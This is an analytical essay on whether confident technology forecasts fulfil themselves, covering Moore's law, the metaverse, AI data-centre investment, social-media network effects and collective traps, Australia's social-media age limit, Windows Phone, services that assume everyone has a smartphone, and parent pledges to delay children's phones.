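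The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a technology keeps improving along a particular path partly because people have a stake in that improvement and believe it will continue. They invest in that path and neglect the alternatives, which then look worse because nobody has improved them. MacKenzie complained that economists and sociologists had studied the effects of Moore's law but treated its causes as outside their fields.

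Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. An American consortium led by Intel began developing it in 1997 and hoped to have it in factories within about ten years, but chipmakers first used it in large-scale production around 2019. A technology more than a decade late usually loses its funding. The industry kept paying for this one because it was sure it would need finer circuits. In 2012 Intel alone committed about $4 billion to the Dutch toolmaker ASML, partly to speed up the work.

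### What physics and falling costs decided

The opposing view is that Moore described a trend that would have continued anyway. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* derives the law from a learning curve, in which the cost of an electronic switch falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The pattern goes back to mechanical switches and vacuum tubes, long before Moore's article.

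Costs fall as cumulative output grows, so how quickly they fall depends on how fast companies build. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of a switch by 30%. If output doubles every year, a switch costs about 3% of its original price after ten years. If output doubles every two years, the switch still costs about 17%, nearly six times as much. Companies that expect a huge market build more factories, so their costs fall sooner.

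Chipmakers also had an unusual advantage from physics that optimism could not have created. Smaller transistors were faster, used less power and cost less, so engineers gave up very little by shrinking them. On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly asked whether such curves are self-fulfilling or reveal something deep in technology itself. He described a graph of rising speeds that had pointed to a Moon landing about a third of a century earlier than enthusiasts expected. But that curve depended heavily on a budget, since the Moon landings ended in 1972 once the American government stopped paying for them.

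The roadmap's record is mixed. The 1994 edition predicted that features of 70 nanometres would allow memory chips of 64 gigabits by 2010, according to Semiconductor Digest. Manufacturers reached smaller features than that, but the largest memory chips they were mass-producing in 2010 held only 4 gigabits. But a chapter in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) finds that prices of advanced chips began to fall faster in the mid-1990s, soon after the first roadmaps. The roadmaps may have helped, though sales of personal computers were also booming.

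By 2016 the pace had slowed. Heat was a growing problem as engineers packed circuits more tightly, and new factories cost billions of dollars. According to MIT Technology Review, Intel had postponed its 10-nanometre chips from 2016 to late 2017. It didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. The last international roadmap, published in 2016, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in the early 2020s. domain-b's *Limit to smallness spells obit for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the roadmap's successor would be the first not to assume Moore's law. Exactly when progress slowed is less clear. Official figures cited in Postrel's *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* show that computer chip prices fell by 48% a year in 2000–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that much of this slowdown is an illusion, because Intel had stopped cutting the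 prices of its older chips and the official method missed the improvement in new ones.

Intel is the best evidence that Moore's law was not purely self-fulfilling. It had more reason than any other company to believe in the schedule and spent heavily to meet it, but was still years late. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept packing more transistors onto each chip after the industry had officially stopped promising the old pace, because customers such as Apple would pay for them. Belief in Moore's law probably mattered most in the 1990s, when it helped hundreds of companies work to the same dates. Without that belief, denser chips would almost certainly still have come, perhaps some years later.

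### High-definition television, 3D television and the metaverse

Companies and governments have been just as confident about technologies that did not arrive as promised. Japan's public broadcaster began research on high-definition television in the 1960s and had a working analogue system by the 1980s. When Japan proposed its system as a world standard in 1986, European governments and manufacturers feared losing their television industry and started a rival project. Van Lente uses this race to show how strongly people felt that they must not be left out of technological progress. But in 1990 an American company proposed a fully digital system, which made both analogue designs look out of date. Europe abandoned its project in 1993, and Japan eventually switched off its analogue service. People did get high-definition television, but years later than the original rivals had expected and in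 a form neither had planned.

3D television had less to offer viewers. After the success of the film *Avatar* in 2009, most large manufacturers brought out 3D sets and several broadcasters launched 3D channels. By 2013 the BBC was suspending its 3D programming. About half of the British households with a 3D set had watched the opening of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but only around 5% watched that year's Christmas programmes in 3D. Many viewers had the technology because it came with their new television, but didn't want to put on the glasses. The last big manufacturers dropped 3D in 2017.

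In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade. The division building it lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, though some of that went on smart glasses and other products. Meta's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2022, while the company had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. In early 2026 Meta laid off about a tenth of the division's staff and closed several of its game studios.

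A promise can set off a real race to develop a technology and still disappoint. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde describe how enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells led to competition both in developing them and in making claims about them, before expectations collapsed.

The chip roadmaps had an advantage over Meta's plan because they depended mostly on companies that sold to one another. These companies knew about the target, would lose money by missing it, and had buyers waiting. Software companies used up each improvement in chips almost at once. Microsoft Word, for example, grew from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about 2 million by the mid-1990s, so its users needed better computers. In Ferraro and colleagues' terms, the supporters of Meta's plan had the power to change only half of the arrangements. Meta could order its own engineers to build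 virtual worlds, but it could not make people spend their evenings there.

Chipmakers could also sell each step of their progress. A chip with twice as many transistors was worth buying even if progress stopped the next day, and its sales paid for the next generation. Virtual worlds are much less attractive while they are empty, so Meta had to cover years of losses from its advertising business. Viewers did want the sharper pictures that analogue high-definition television offered, but it failed because someone found a better way to provide them. We can't estimate from a few famous cases how often confident forecasts fail, but these cases do show that tens of billions of dollars and a determined chief executive are not enough to make a forecast come true.

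### Spending on AI data centres

AI has a counterpart to Moore's law. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall predictably as its makers use more data and computing power. Companies could use such scaling laws to plan models they had not yet built. As with the learning curve for chips, believing in the relationship doesn't change it, but it does affect how much people will spend on more data and computing power.

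Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent a combined $400 billion or so on data centres and other equipment in 2025, and Brookings reported that they then announced $650 billion for 2026. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That November, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, while he expected its revenue to reach an annual rate of about $20 billion.

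Executives have mostly defended the spending by arguing that investing too little is the greater risk. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a bigger risk in being too slow if superintelligence came early.

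Neither man needs to think that powerful AI is inevitable for this to make sense. Let *w* be the chance that AI pays off on the scale they hope, *L* the loss from overspending if it doesn't, and *M* the loss from having spent too little if it does. Heavy spending is worthwhile when

*wM* > (1 − *w*)*L*, or *w* > *L*/(*L* + *M*).

If falling behind would cost four times as much as overspending, building is worthwhile once the odds that the forecast is right exceed 20%. A chief executive who privately put those odds at one in four would still build. This weakens the charge that belief in inevitability drives the investment, because a company could drop the belief and leave its budget unchanged. But the loss from falling behind depends partly on what rivals do. A company that is late to a market its competitors have already taken loses more than one that is late along with everyone else. As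 in an assurance game, each company has more reason to spend if it expects the others to.

The spending then makes further development more likely. Orders for AI chips pay for the design of better ones and for new factories. Electricity companies plan power stations and lines around the demand that data centre owners forecast. In 2024, for instance, the owner of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania decided to restart it because Microsoft had agreed to buy its power for twenty years. Once a company has paid for a data centre, using it is better than leaving it idle as long as it earns more than its running costs. A project may therefore be worth continuing even if nobody would start it from scratch.

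Debt adds pressure to keep building. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the next month. To repay their debts, borrowers must find customers for the computing power, and their lenders gain an interest in AI's success. But debt can also end a boom, because lenders who lose confidence stop lending. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Several, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt. Their cables later carried cheap internet traffic, so the forecast helped the technology even though it ruined many investors. AI chips would be less useful after a bust because they become outdated within a few years, though the buildings and power lines last much longer.

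The companies say they are responding to customers. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was earning money from new computing capacity as fast as it could install it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said at about the same time that demand exceeded supply and would continue to do so until at least the following summer. In the metaverse, by contrast, Meta built far more than people wanted to use. If customers are already waiting for capacity, a company can justify another data centre without relying on a forecast.

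Some of those customers are spending money that investors gave them in the hope of future AI. In January 2026 Microsoft reported about $625 billion of contracts for future services, roughly 45% of it from OpenAI. OpenAI could meet its commitments only if its sales grew enormously or investors kept funding it. Measured demand therefore partly reflects expectations about the future, although a growing number of ordinary businesses and individuals are paying for AI because it is useful to them now.

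In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently trained with far less computing power than its American rivals used. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought companies might need fewer chips. Within two weeks, Meta had stood by its spending plans, and Alphabet and Amazon had announced large increases. Someone who believes in self-fulfilling forecasts could say that the companies were too committed to respond to the news. The companies argued that cheaper AI would have more uses, as cheaper transistors did, and that they would still need the data centres.

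## Social media and joining because everyone else is expected to join

Meta could not get people to spend time in an empty virtual world, but billions of people use its older products, and many of them joined because their friends had joined or were about to. Economists call this a network effect, which means that a product's value to one person changes as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless until someone else has one. When the effect is strong, people's guesses about what others will do can determine whether a product succeeds, even if everyone agrees on how good it is.

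### One product, two outcomes

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled a market in which people must decide whether to buy a product before they know how many others will. A person is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's worth to that person apart from the network and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network expected to have *y* members. Firms then decide how much to sell, taking these expectations as given. If the networks turn out to be as large as people expected, the market is in a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium.

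On a hypothetical campus of 100 students, a new social network is worthless without other members. Each student who joins loses time and privacy worth 20 units and gains 0.5 units for every other member. A student who expects *n* others to join therefore expects a net gain of 0.5*n* − 20, which is positive only if *n* is more than 40.

If every student expects 10 others to join, joining looks like a loss of 15 and nobody joins. They guessed slightly too high, so next time they will expect nobody to join, and they will be right. If every student expects 90 others to join, joining looks like a gain of 25 and they all join. Each then finds 99 others and gains 29.5. Because the students, the network and the cost are the same in both cases, the belief that everyone will join is arbitrary in Biggs's sense.

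When networks compete, expectations can also determine which one wins. Katz and Shapiro found that when people expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it does dominate. They didn't try to explain where the expectations come from, but reputation, advertising and confident founders could all be sources.

In their model this happens only when rival products don't work together. If members of one network could reach members of all the others, it wouldn't matter which one a person joined, and there would be a single equilibrium. A company with a large network or a good reputation therefore tends to resist compatibility, even when society would benefit from it.

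### A network its members would rather not have

In the first example, the students are all glad that everyone joined. Suppose instead that all 100 students join and each ends up at −5, compared with 0 if nobody had joined, because the network takes up their evenings and makes them anxious. A student who left alone would be at −15, because their friends arrange everything on the network.

Each student is better off by 10 staying on the network than being the only one to leave, so everyone stays, although each would be better off by 5 if the network closed. A researcher who asked students how much they would need to be paid to give it up would hear 10, and might conclude that the network was doing them good. That conclusion wrongly assumes that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it.

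This is a collective trap, but whether changing the students' expectations would free them depends on how a student would feel as the only member. If a lone member would be at −3, a student who expected an empty network would stay out, as in an assurance game. If a lone member would be at +3, perhaps because of videos from outside the campus, each student would join whatever the others did. Changing expectations wouldn't then be enough, and the students would need a way to stop one another from joining.

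### Facebook's campuses and the purchase of Instagram

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and at first admitted only people with a Harvard email address. More than half of the undergraduates joined within about a month. The site then opened at Columbia, Stanford and Yale, spread to other colleges and high schools, and let in the general public in September 2006.

The worked example shows why this was a good way to start. Imagine ten campuses of 100 students, where members benefit only from others on their own campus. If a new network attracts 100 members spread evenly, each campus has ten, and they will probably leave. If all 100 are on one campus, every student there is a member and each gains 29.5.

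According to David Kirkpatrick's history *The Facebook Effect*, when a college already had a popular network of its own, Facebook also opened at other colleges nearby. Friends at those colleges then urged students at the first to switch. Students didn't need to believe that social media was inevitable, only that their classmates would soon be on Facebook, and on a small campus they could see this happening.

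By 2012 Facebook was worried about losing this advantage. In February of that year Mark Zuckerberg emailed his finance chief, David Ebersman, about buying young companies such as Instagram, a photo-sharing app. Ebersman asked whether the aim was to neutralise a competitor, hire talented people or improve Facebook's product. Zuckerberg answered that it was a combination of neutralising a competitor and improving the product. He explained that social products have network effects, so once a company wins at one way of sharing, it is hard for others to displace it unless they do something different. "What we're really buying is time," he wrote. Less than an hour later, he added that he hadn't meant to suggest buying companies to stop them from competing. In April Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees and about 30 million users.

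Zuckerberg seems to have thought that some company would come to dominate photo sharing on phones and that it should be Facebook. Facebook became that company by buying Instagram. We can't tell from the purchase whether an independent Instagram would have overtaken Facebook, stayed small or sold itself to someone else.

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and later the messaging service WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, now called Meta. The commission had to show that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the case, whatever its position in 2012, and Boasberg found that it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. The commission announced an appeal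 in January 2026.

TikTok's growth is good evidence that a network with many users doesn't stay dominant forever. TikTok showed people videos by strangers, chosen by an algorithm, so newcomers could enjoy it before their friends joined. Zuckerberg had allowed for an exception like this, where a rival did something different.

### Google+

Google already had a huge number of users and far more money to spend on a social network than Zuckerberg had at Harvard. It launched Google+ in June 2011, and more than 10 million people joined in about two weeks. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, had tied part of every employee's bonus to the company's success in social products. Google later created Google+ profiles automatically for new Gmail users and for a time required one to comment on YouTube.

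People signed up for Google+ but did little there. In early 2012 the research company comScore estimated that visitors using personal computers spent about three minutes a month on the site, compared with six or seven hours on Facebook. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the service to consumers, it said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds.

In the model, each member adds 0.5 because members are assumed to be active. Google could give people accounts, but it couldn't make them expect their friends to post there instead of on Facebook. Most people's friends were already on Facebook, so moving would have been worthwhile only if many of them had moved together. Google+ may also have been less appealing for other reasons, so its failure doesn't isolate the effect of expectations. It does show that a rich company can announce a new network, promote it to almost everyone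 online and still fail to attract enough active users.

### What students would pay to quit together

The best evidence that social media can be a collective trap comes from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2025). The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they valued TikTok and Instagram, first if they quit alone and then if their whole campus quit. In a 2024 draft with the same main results, the final sample was 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram, and 272 users of map apps for comparison. The average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women.

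To encourage honest answers, the researchers attached real money to the choices. Students chose repeatedly between keeping the app and giving it up for four weeks in return for some amount of money, until the researchers had narrowed each student's price to a range of $20. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the researchers selected a student and the offer was higher than that student's price, the student would quit and receive the full offer. Because a student's price had no effect on the offer, a student who exaggerated could miss a good offer and gain nothing.

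The researchers next asked for each student's price if all the other participating students at the university had also been asked to quit for money. Finally, they asked students to choose whether all participants, including themselves, would quit for four weeks or carry on. Students who wanted everyone to quit could show how strongly they felt by turning down money offered for keeping things as they were.

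| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price to quit when the others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of having everyone quit | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who wanted everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who preferred a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

About nine in ten users wanted money to quit alone, yet on average they would have paid for everyone to quit together. The result is clearer for TikTok, where the median user would have paid $10 for a shared break. The median Instagram user would have wanted $10 to accept one, so the average Instagram user's willingness to pay comes from a large minority with strong feelings. Non-users disliked the platforms even more. On average, they would have paid $65 for others to quit TikTok and $39 for others to quit Instagram, though the Instagram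 figure comes from only 25 people.

The last row of the table comes from a hypothetical question with no money involved. Counting non-users, 57% of students preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. Only 5% said the same about map apps, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology or big companies.

Far fewer TikTok users wanted a world without the app than wanted the campus to quit it for a month. Many may have liked the idea of a shared break without wanting the app gone for ever. More Instagram users wanted a world without Instagram than wanted the campus to quit it for a month, so it's unwise to read much into any single percentage.

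*Product market traps in social media*, a summary for policymakers by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why people kept using platforms they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The others mentioned entertainment, information, addiction and convenience.

### Whether the students could free themselves

The three prices also help show what kind of trap the students are in. If a campus without TikTok counts as 0, the average TikTok user is at −24 when everyone uses it and at −79 after quitting alone, a further loss of 55. If the others have quit, continuing to use TikTok is worth 39.

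| The average TikTok user | The others use TikTok | The others have quit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| Quits | −$79 | $0 |

These sums are rough because they combine averages from separate questions and assume that every student asked to quit did so. Using TikTok is still better in both columns, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Bursztyn and colleagues reach the same conclusion and warn that helping people to coordinate may not be enough. Students who had agreed to quit together would be tempted to go back, partly because the rest of the world would still be posting.

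A student who correctly expects classmates to stay on TikTok has a stronger reason to stay, valuing it at $55 instead of $39. But most users would apparently stay even if they expected their classmates to leave, so beliefs about others can explain only part of why people stay.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who accepted, so the trap is probably less common among students in general. The researchers had promised to carry out a campus-wide break only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. They never did, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a break at about 45% on average. Students who thought the break more likely didn't value the platform's existence any more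 highly, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

The scales also differed, because students couldn't name a negative price for quitting alone, which anyone can do for free. The researchers checked whether this mattered by assuming that everyone who asked for no payment would have paid $210 to quit. The average price for quitting alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

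The same team also asked about products that people buy partly for status. According to Bursztyn's 2025 registration of the studies, they planned to ask 500 people whether they would prefer a world without luxury goods, a world without iPhones, and a new iPhone every two years instead of every year. Large shares of those who answered preferred a world without luxury goods and a slower release of new phones. A new model makes last year's phone look old, so buyers may spend money just to keep the status they had. These questions were hypothetical, however, so people could disapprove of luxury without giving anything up.

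None of this explains much about how the platforms first grew. The average student in the experiment was about two years old when Facebook opened. According to the researchers, the first people to join a platform usually like it for its own sake, because it has too few members for anyone to feel left out. As it grows, staying away gets more unpleasant, and more of the newcomers are people who would rather it didn't exist. Facebook's early members at Harvard probably joined because they liked it. The trap better explains why large platforms keep growing, and why heavy use is weak evidence that people are glad to have them.

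A company can also gain users by making things worse for people who don't join. Bursztyn and colleagues give two examples: TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them. They think regulators should look closely at features whose main effect is to harm non-users. They are less sure that breaking up large platforms would help, because people can feel left out of several small networks as well as one big one.

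### Australia's minimum age

People who want to use social media less can try to do it together, through measures such as school phone bans or parents' pledges. Some of the researchers behind the experiment have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media at the same time. Governments can go further by changing the rules for everyone at once, and Australia was the first to do so nationally for children. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies there have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law punishes companies that fail to do this, but not children or their parents. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

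eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
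| Thought children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Use fell much less than account ownership, partly because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in. Most children who had accounts before the law still had one, because the companies had barely tried to remove them. When eSafety asked children why they still had accounts, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common answer was that the account already listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

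The children's beliefs about one another changed more than their behaviour did. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%, though just as many as before worried that their own child would be left out. One child aged 10 to 12 wrote that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". Changes like these could loosen a trap, but eSafety suspects that publicity about the law caused them, since so few children had lost their accounts. They may fade if children notice that most of their friends are still on the platforms.

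*Why Bans Fail* (2026), a survey of 507 Australian teenagers in March and April, finds that only about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the country's social media ban and that most believed their peers were still using the platforms. They faced no penalty for using an account and could easily get access from any device, so seeing their friends stop was one of the few things that might have persuaded them to stop too.

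Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, also surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the law and three months after it. According to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose by 9% among those over 16. Without the law, use might also have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds, as it did in the older group, so the law could have reduced their use by more than the fall implies. The groups were small, however. Barnes told NPR that over 85% of those under 16 were still using at least one restricted platform each week.

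The eSafety survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem or wellbeing, and 65% of the children said the law had not affected them. These results are weak evidence of what would happen if most children left social media, because most hadn't. There were some signs that children had switched to messaging services, which the law allows. The share who used them at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23% to 33%.

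In June 2026 the government responded by saying that it would double the maximum penalty for companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). CBS News reported that in October it was still complaining that they were stalling. By 9 December, the communications minister, Anika Wells, was more positive. She says in Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026) that tougher penalties have forced companies to lock more teenagers out, and she threatens stricter rules if they don't do enough. Wells is defending her own policy, so the surveys that eSafety planned for the end of 2026 should be a better guide. If the companies have closed many more accounts by then, those surveys may show whether children miss social media less when their friends have lost it too.

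## Smartphones and the services that assume everyone has one

Smartphones didn't depend at first on people expecting others to buy them. The first member of a social network has nobody to talk to, but the first person to buy an iPhone could already call any telephone in the world, read email, look at maps and browse the web. Apple launched the phone in June 2007 and sold about six million before it opened its App Store. Expectations about other buyers became important later, because of apps. Developers write apps for the phones they expect people to buy, and buyers choose phones they expect to have apps. Economists call this an indirect network effect, because one owner benefits another only by helping to attract developers.

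### The first app stores

Steve Jobs at first told outside developers to write web pages that would run in the iPhone's browser, but Apple changed its policy within months. In November 2007, Google offered developers $10 million in prizes for Android apps, almost a year before anyone could buy an Android phone. In March 2008, the investment firm Kleiner Perkins set up a $100 million fund for companies that would write iPhone apps. Apple's App Store opened that July with about 500 apps. By the middle of 2013, Apple's and Google's stores each had roughly a million.

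A made-up example shows why developers care so much about how many phones run a system. Suppose adapting an app to a new phone system and maintaining it there costs $200,000, and the app earns half a cent on average for every phone that runs the system. Adapting it pays only if the system is on more than 40 million phones. If a billion phones are in use, a developer who expects the new system to win a fifth of them should start work, because 200 million phones would bring in $1 million. A developer who expects 3% should not, because 30 million would bring in only $150,000. If most developers expect 3%, the system will have few apps and buyers will choose something else, so the developers' forecast will probably come true.

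### Windows Phone

Microsoft released Windows Phone in late 2010, when the iPhone and Android already had large app stores. In February 2011 Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, agreed to make Windows Phone its main smartphone system. A month later, the market research firm IDC predicted that Windows would overtake the iPhone in market share by 2015 (Redmondmag, *Smartphone Market To Grow*, 2011; AppleInsider, *IDC predicts Windows Phone will top Apple's iOS in market share*). Gartner (2016), a rival research firm, reported actual sales.

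| System | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Actual share, last quarter of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 80.7% |
| Windows | 20.9% | 1.1% |
| iPhone | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 0.2% |

IDC counted phones shipped and Gartner counted phones sold, but that difference is far too small to explain the error. IDC had repeated its forecast in June 2011 on the condition that Nokia's change of system went smoothly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). The change did not go smoothly. Nokia had announced that it was moving away from its old system, Symbian, long before it could sell Windows phones in large numbers. Larry Dignan, a technology journalist quoted by Redmondmag, warned that Nokia was in effect taking a year off and that customers who left might not come back. Symbian's sales collapsed during 2011, partly because few people want a phone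 that its own maker has given up on, so the expectation that Symbian would decline did help to fulfil itself.

In June 2013 Microsoft (2013) counted more than 160,000 apps and games in its Windows Phone store, less than a fifth of Apple's total. The store lacked some of the most popular apps. Instagram arrived three years after its iPhone version, Snapchat never arrived, and Google blocked a YouTube app that Microsoft had written itself. According to Kerr (2017), Windows Phone's share peaked at about 3% that year. Kerr thinks developers ignored the platform because it never came close to competing with the two leaders. Gartner (2017) reported that its share had fallen to 0.3% by the end of 2016.

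To break the circle, Microsoft had paid developers and even written apps for them, according to an October 2017 tweet by one of its executives, Joe Belfiore, which Meyer (2017) reproduces. But the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest", he wrote. In the example above, a developer with 30 million potential customers is $50,000 short of breaking even. Microsoft could easily cover that for one app, but doing so for 10,000 apps would cost $500 million and still leave the store much smaller than its rivals.

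IDC, Nokia and Microsoft all said they expected Windows Phone to succeed, but developers could see how few phones were selling and acted on that instead. Windows Phone was also at a disadvantage because it came late and Google gave Android to manufacturers free. Expectations probably helped decide which systems survived, but people would have been carrying smartphones in 2015 whichever company had won.

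### When the ticket machine goes

The US Census Bureau found that 90% of American households had a smartphone in 2021. According to the Pew Research Center, ownership among American adults rose from 35% in 2011 to about 90% in 2023, though it was below 80% among people over 65. An organisation that sees such figures may decide it no longer needs to offer an alternative to its smartphone service.

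Services usually stop catering for people without smartphones for financial reasons. If a car park's ticket machine costs £2,000 a year to run and takes 20,000 payments, each payment costs 10p. Once most drivers pay by app and the machine takes only 1,000 payments a year, each one costs £2. The owner removes the machine, and the remaining drivers have to get a smartphone or park somewhere else. In 2023 several English councils were replacing machines with apps, partly because phone companies were switching off the 3G networks that the machines used. Michael Gove, the minister responsible for local government, urged them to keep other ways to pay.

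Airlines and banks have made similar changes. In November 2025 Ryanair stopped accepting boarding passes printed at home, after saying that nearly 80% of its passengers already used digital ones. Its staff will still print a pass for a passenger who has checked in online but whose phone has died. European rules introduced in 2019 require a second proof of identity for many online payments, and many banks chose to ask for it through a phone. Britain's financial regulator had to remind them to offer an alternative to customers without a phone. Banks also closed about 6,000 British branches between 2015 and 2024, so customers who can't use an app often have farther to travel.

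Some workers can't earn anything without a smartphone, because delivery and ride-hailing companies offer jobs only through an app. Other employers expect staff to use their own phones to log in or check their shifts. A California court ruled in 2014 that employers who require staff to make work calls on personal phones must pay a reasonable share of the bill.

The consequences are most serious when a government assumes that everyone has a smartphone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many Chinese cities made people show a health code on a phone to take a train or enter a hospital. Guards turned away older people who had no smartphone, and in November 2020 the central government ordered services to keep alternatives for them. From January 2023 to January 2025, migrants had to use a smartphone app to book an appointment to seek asylum at the US border with Mexico.

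In 2023 a House of Lords committee reported that 1.7 million British households had no fixed or mobile internet at home, and that about 2.4 million people couldn't complete a single basic task needed to get online. Some of these people had smartphones, but those who couldn't install a parking app still couldn't use one.

The belief that everyone has a smartphone was already close to true when most of these organisations acted on it. It became closer to true afterwards, because some people who had managed without a smartphone no longer could. But the organisations might have made the same changes without this belief, simply to save money. A car park owner who knew that 5% of drivers had no smartphone might still have removed the payment machine.

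England's railway ticket offices show that this kind of change isn't automatic. In July 2023 train companies proposed closing nearly all of them, arguing that they sold only about 12% of tickets. The public sent in 750,000 responses, most of them hostile, and in October the government asked the companies to withdraw the plan. The offices stayed open because ministers decided that the minority who used them still mattered, not because passengers had changed how they bought tickets. Belief in inevitability can therefore explain why smartphones became compulsory better than it can explain why anyone invented them, since a company or government can choose at any time to keep a ticket office open.

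### Parents and the only child without a phone

Parents face the same pressure from other families. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) analyses official British survey data showing that about 40% of children aged 8 or 9 had their own smartphone in autumn 2024, compared with 58% at age 10 and 89% at age 11. A parent who would prefer to wait has to consider that classmates may arrange their social lives on phones and leave the child out. Each parent who gives in makes it harder for other parents to wait.

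A group of parents in Austin, Texas, started the Wait Until 8th pledge in 2017 to deal with this. Parents promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14, but the promise takes effect only if at least ten families from the same grade and school sign. Wait Until 8th keeps the families anonymous until then, and afterwards sends them one another's names. The pledge allows basic phones that only call and text.

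The condition makes signing nearly free of risk, because parents are committed only if enough others sign that their child won't be the only one without a smartphone. The anonymity also means that nobody has to be the first to admit to disapproving of other families' choices. But ten families may be only a tenth of a grade, so most of a child's classmates could still have smartphones. There is also no penalty for breaking the promise.

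*A Tipping Point* (Wait Until 8th, 2017) reported that more than 6,000 families had signed the pledge by the end of 2017. By September 2026, more than 155,000 parents had signed, still less than 1% of the number of American children in the grades it covers. *Wait Until 8th?* (Stern, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 mothers who had first heard of the pledge in 2018, when their children were in third grade. Some waited until eighth grade or later to give their children phones. Others did so earlier, usually choosing a phone with few apps and no social media. Many had liked the idea of deciding together, but found a shared date hard to keep to as their children's needs diverged.

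The British campaign Smartphone Free Childhood began in February 2024, when Daisy Greenwell posted on Instagram that she felt trapped by the norm of giving children smartphones and was looking for other parents who would wait with her. The resulting WhatsApp group reached its limit of 1,023 members within a day. The campaign's pact asks parents to wait until a child is 14 and shows them that others in the same school year have signed. By early 2026, more than 165,000 parents at about 15,600 schools had joined, an average of about eleven per school, though they were very unevenly spread.

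Local head teachers in St Albans jointly asked parents to delay buying their children smartphones. At Cunningham Hill Junior School, ownership among final-year pupils fell from 75% to 12% within a year. It was 3% in the next year's class, compared with 73% nationally. Unlike the average TikTok user in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, these parents seem to have been in an assurance game, and many had probably bought phones mainly because they expected other parents to. The school is exceptional, however. Veramendi found only 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed, compared with roughly 12,000 where fewer than 5% had. Campaigns usually depended on one determined parent, and many never gained much support.

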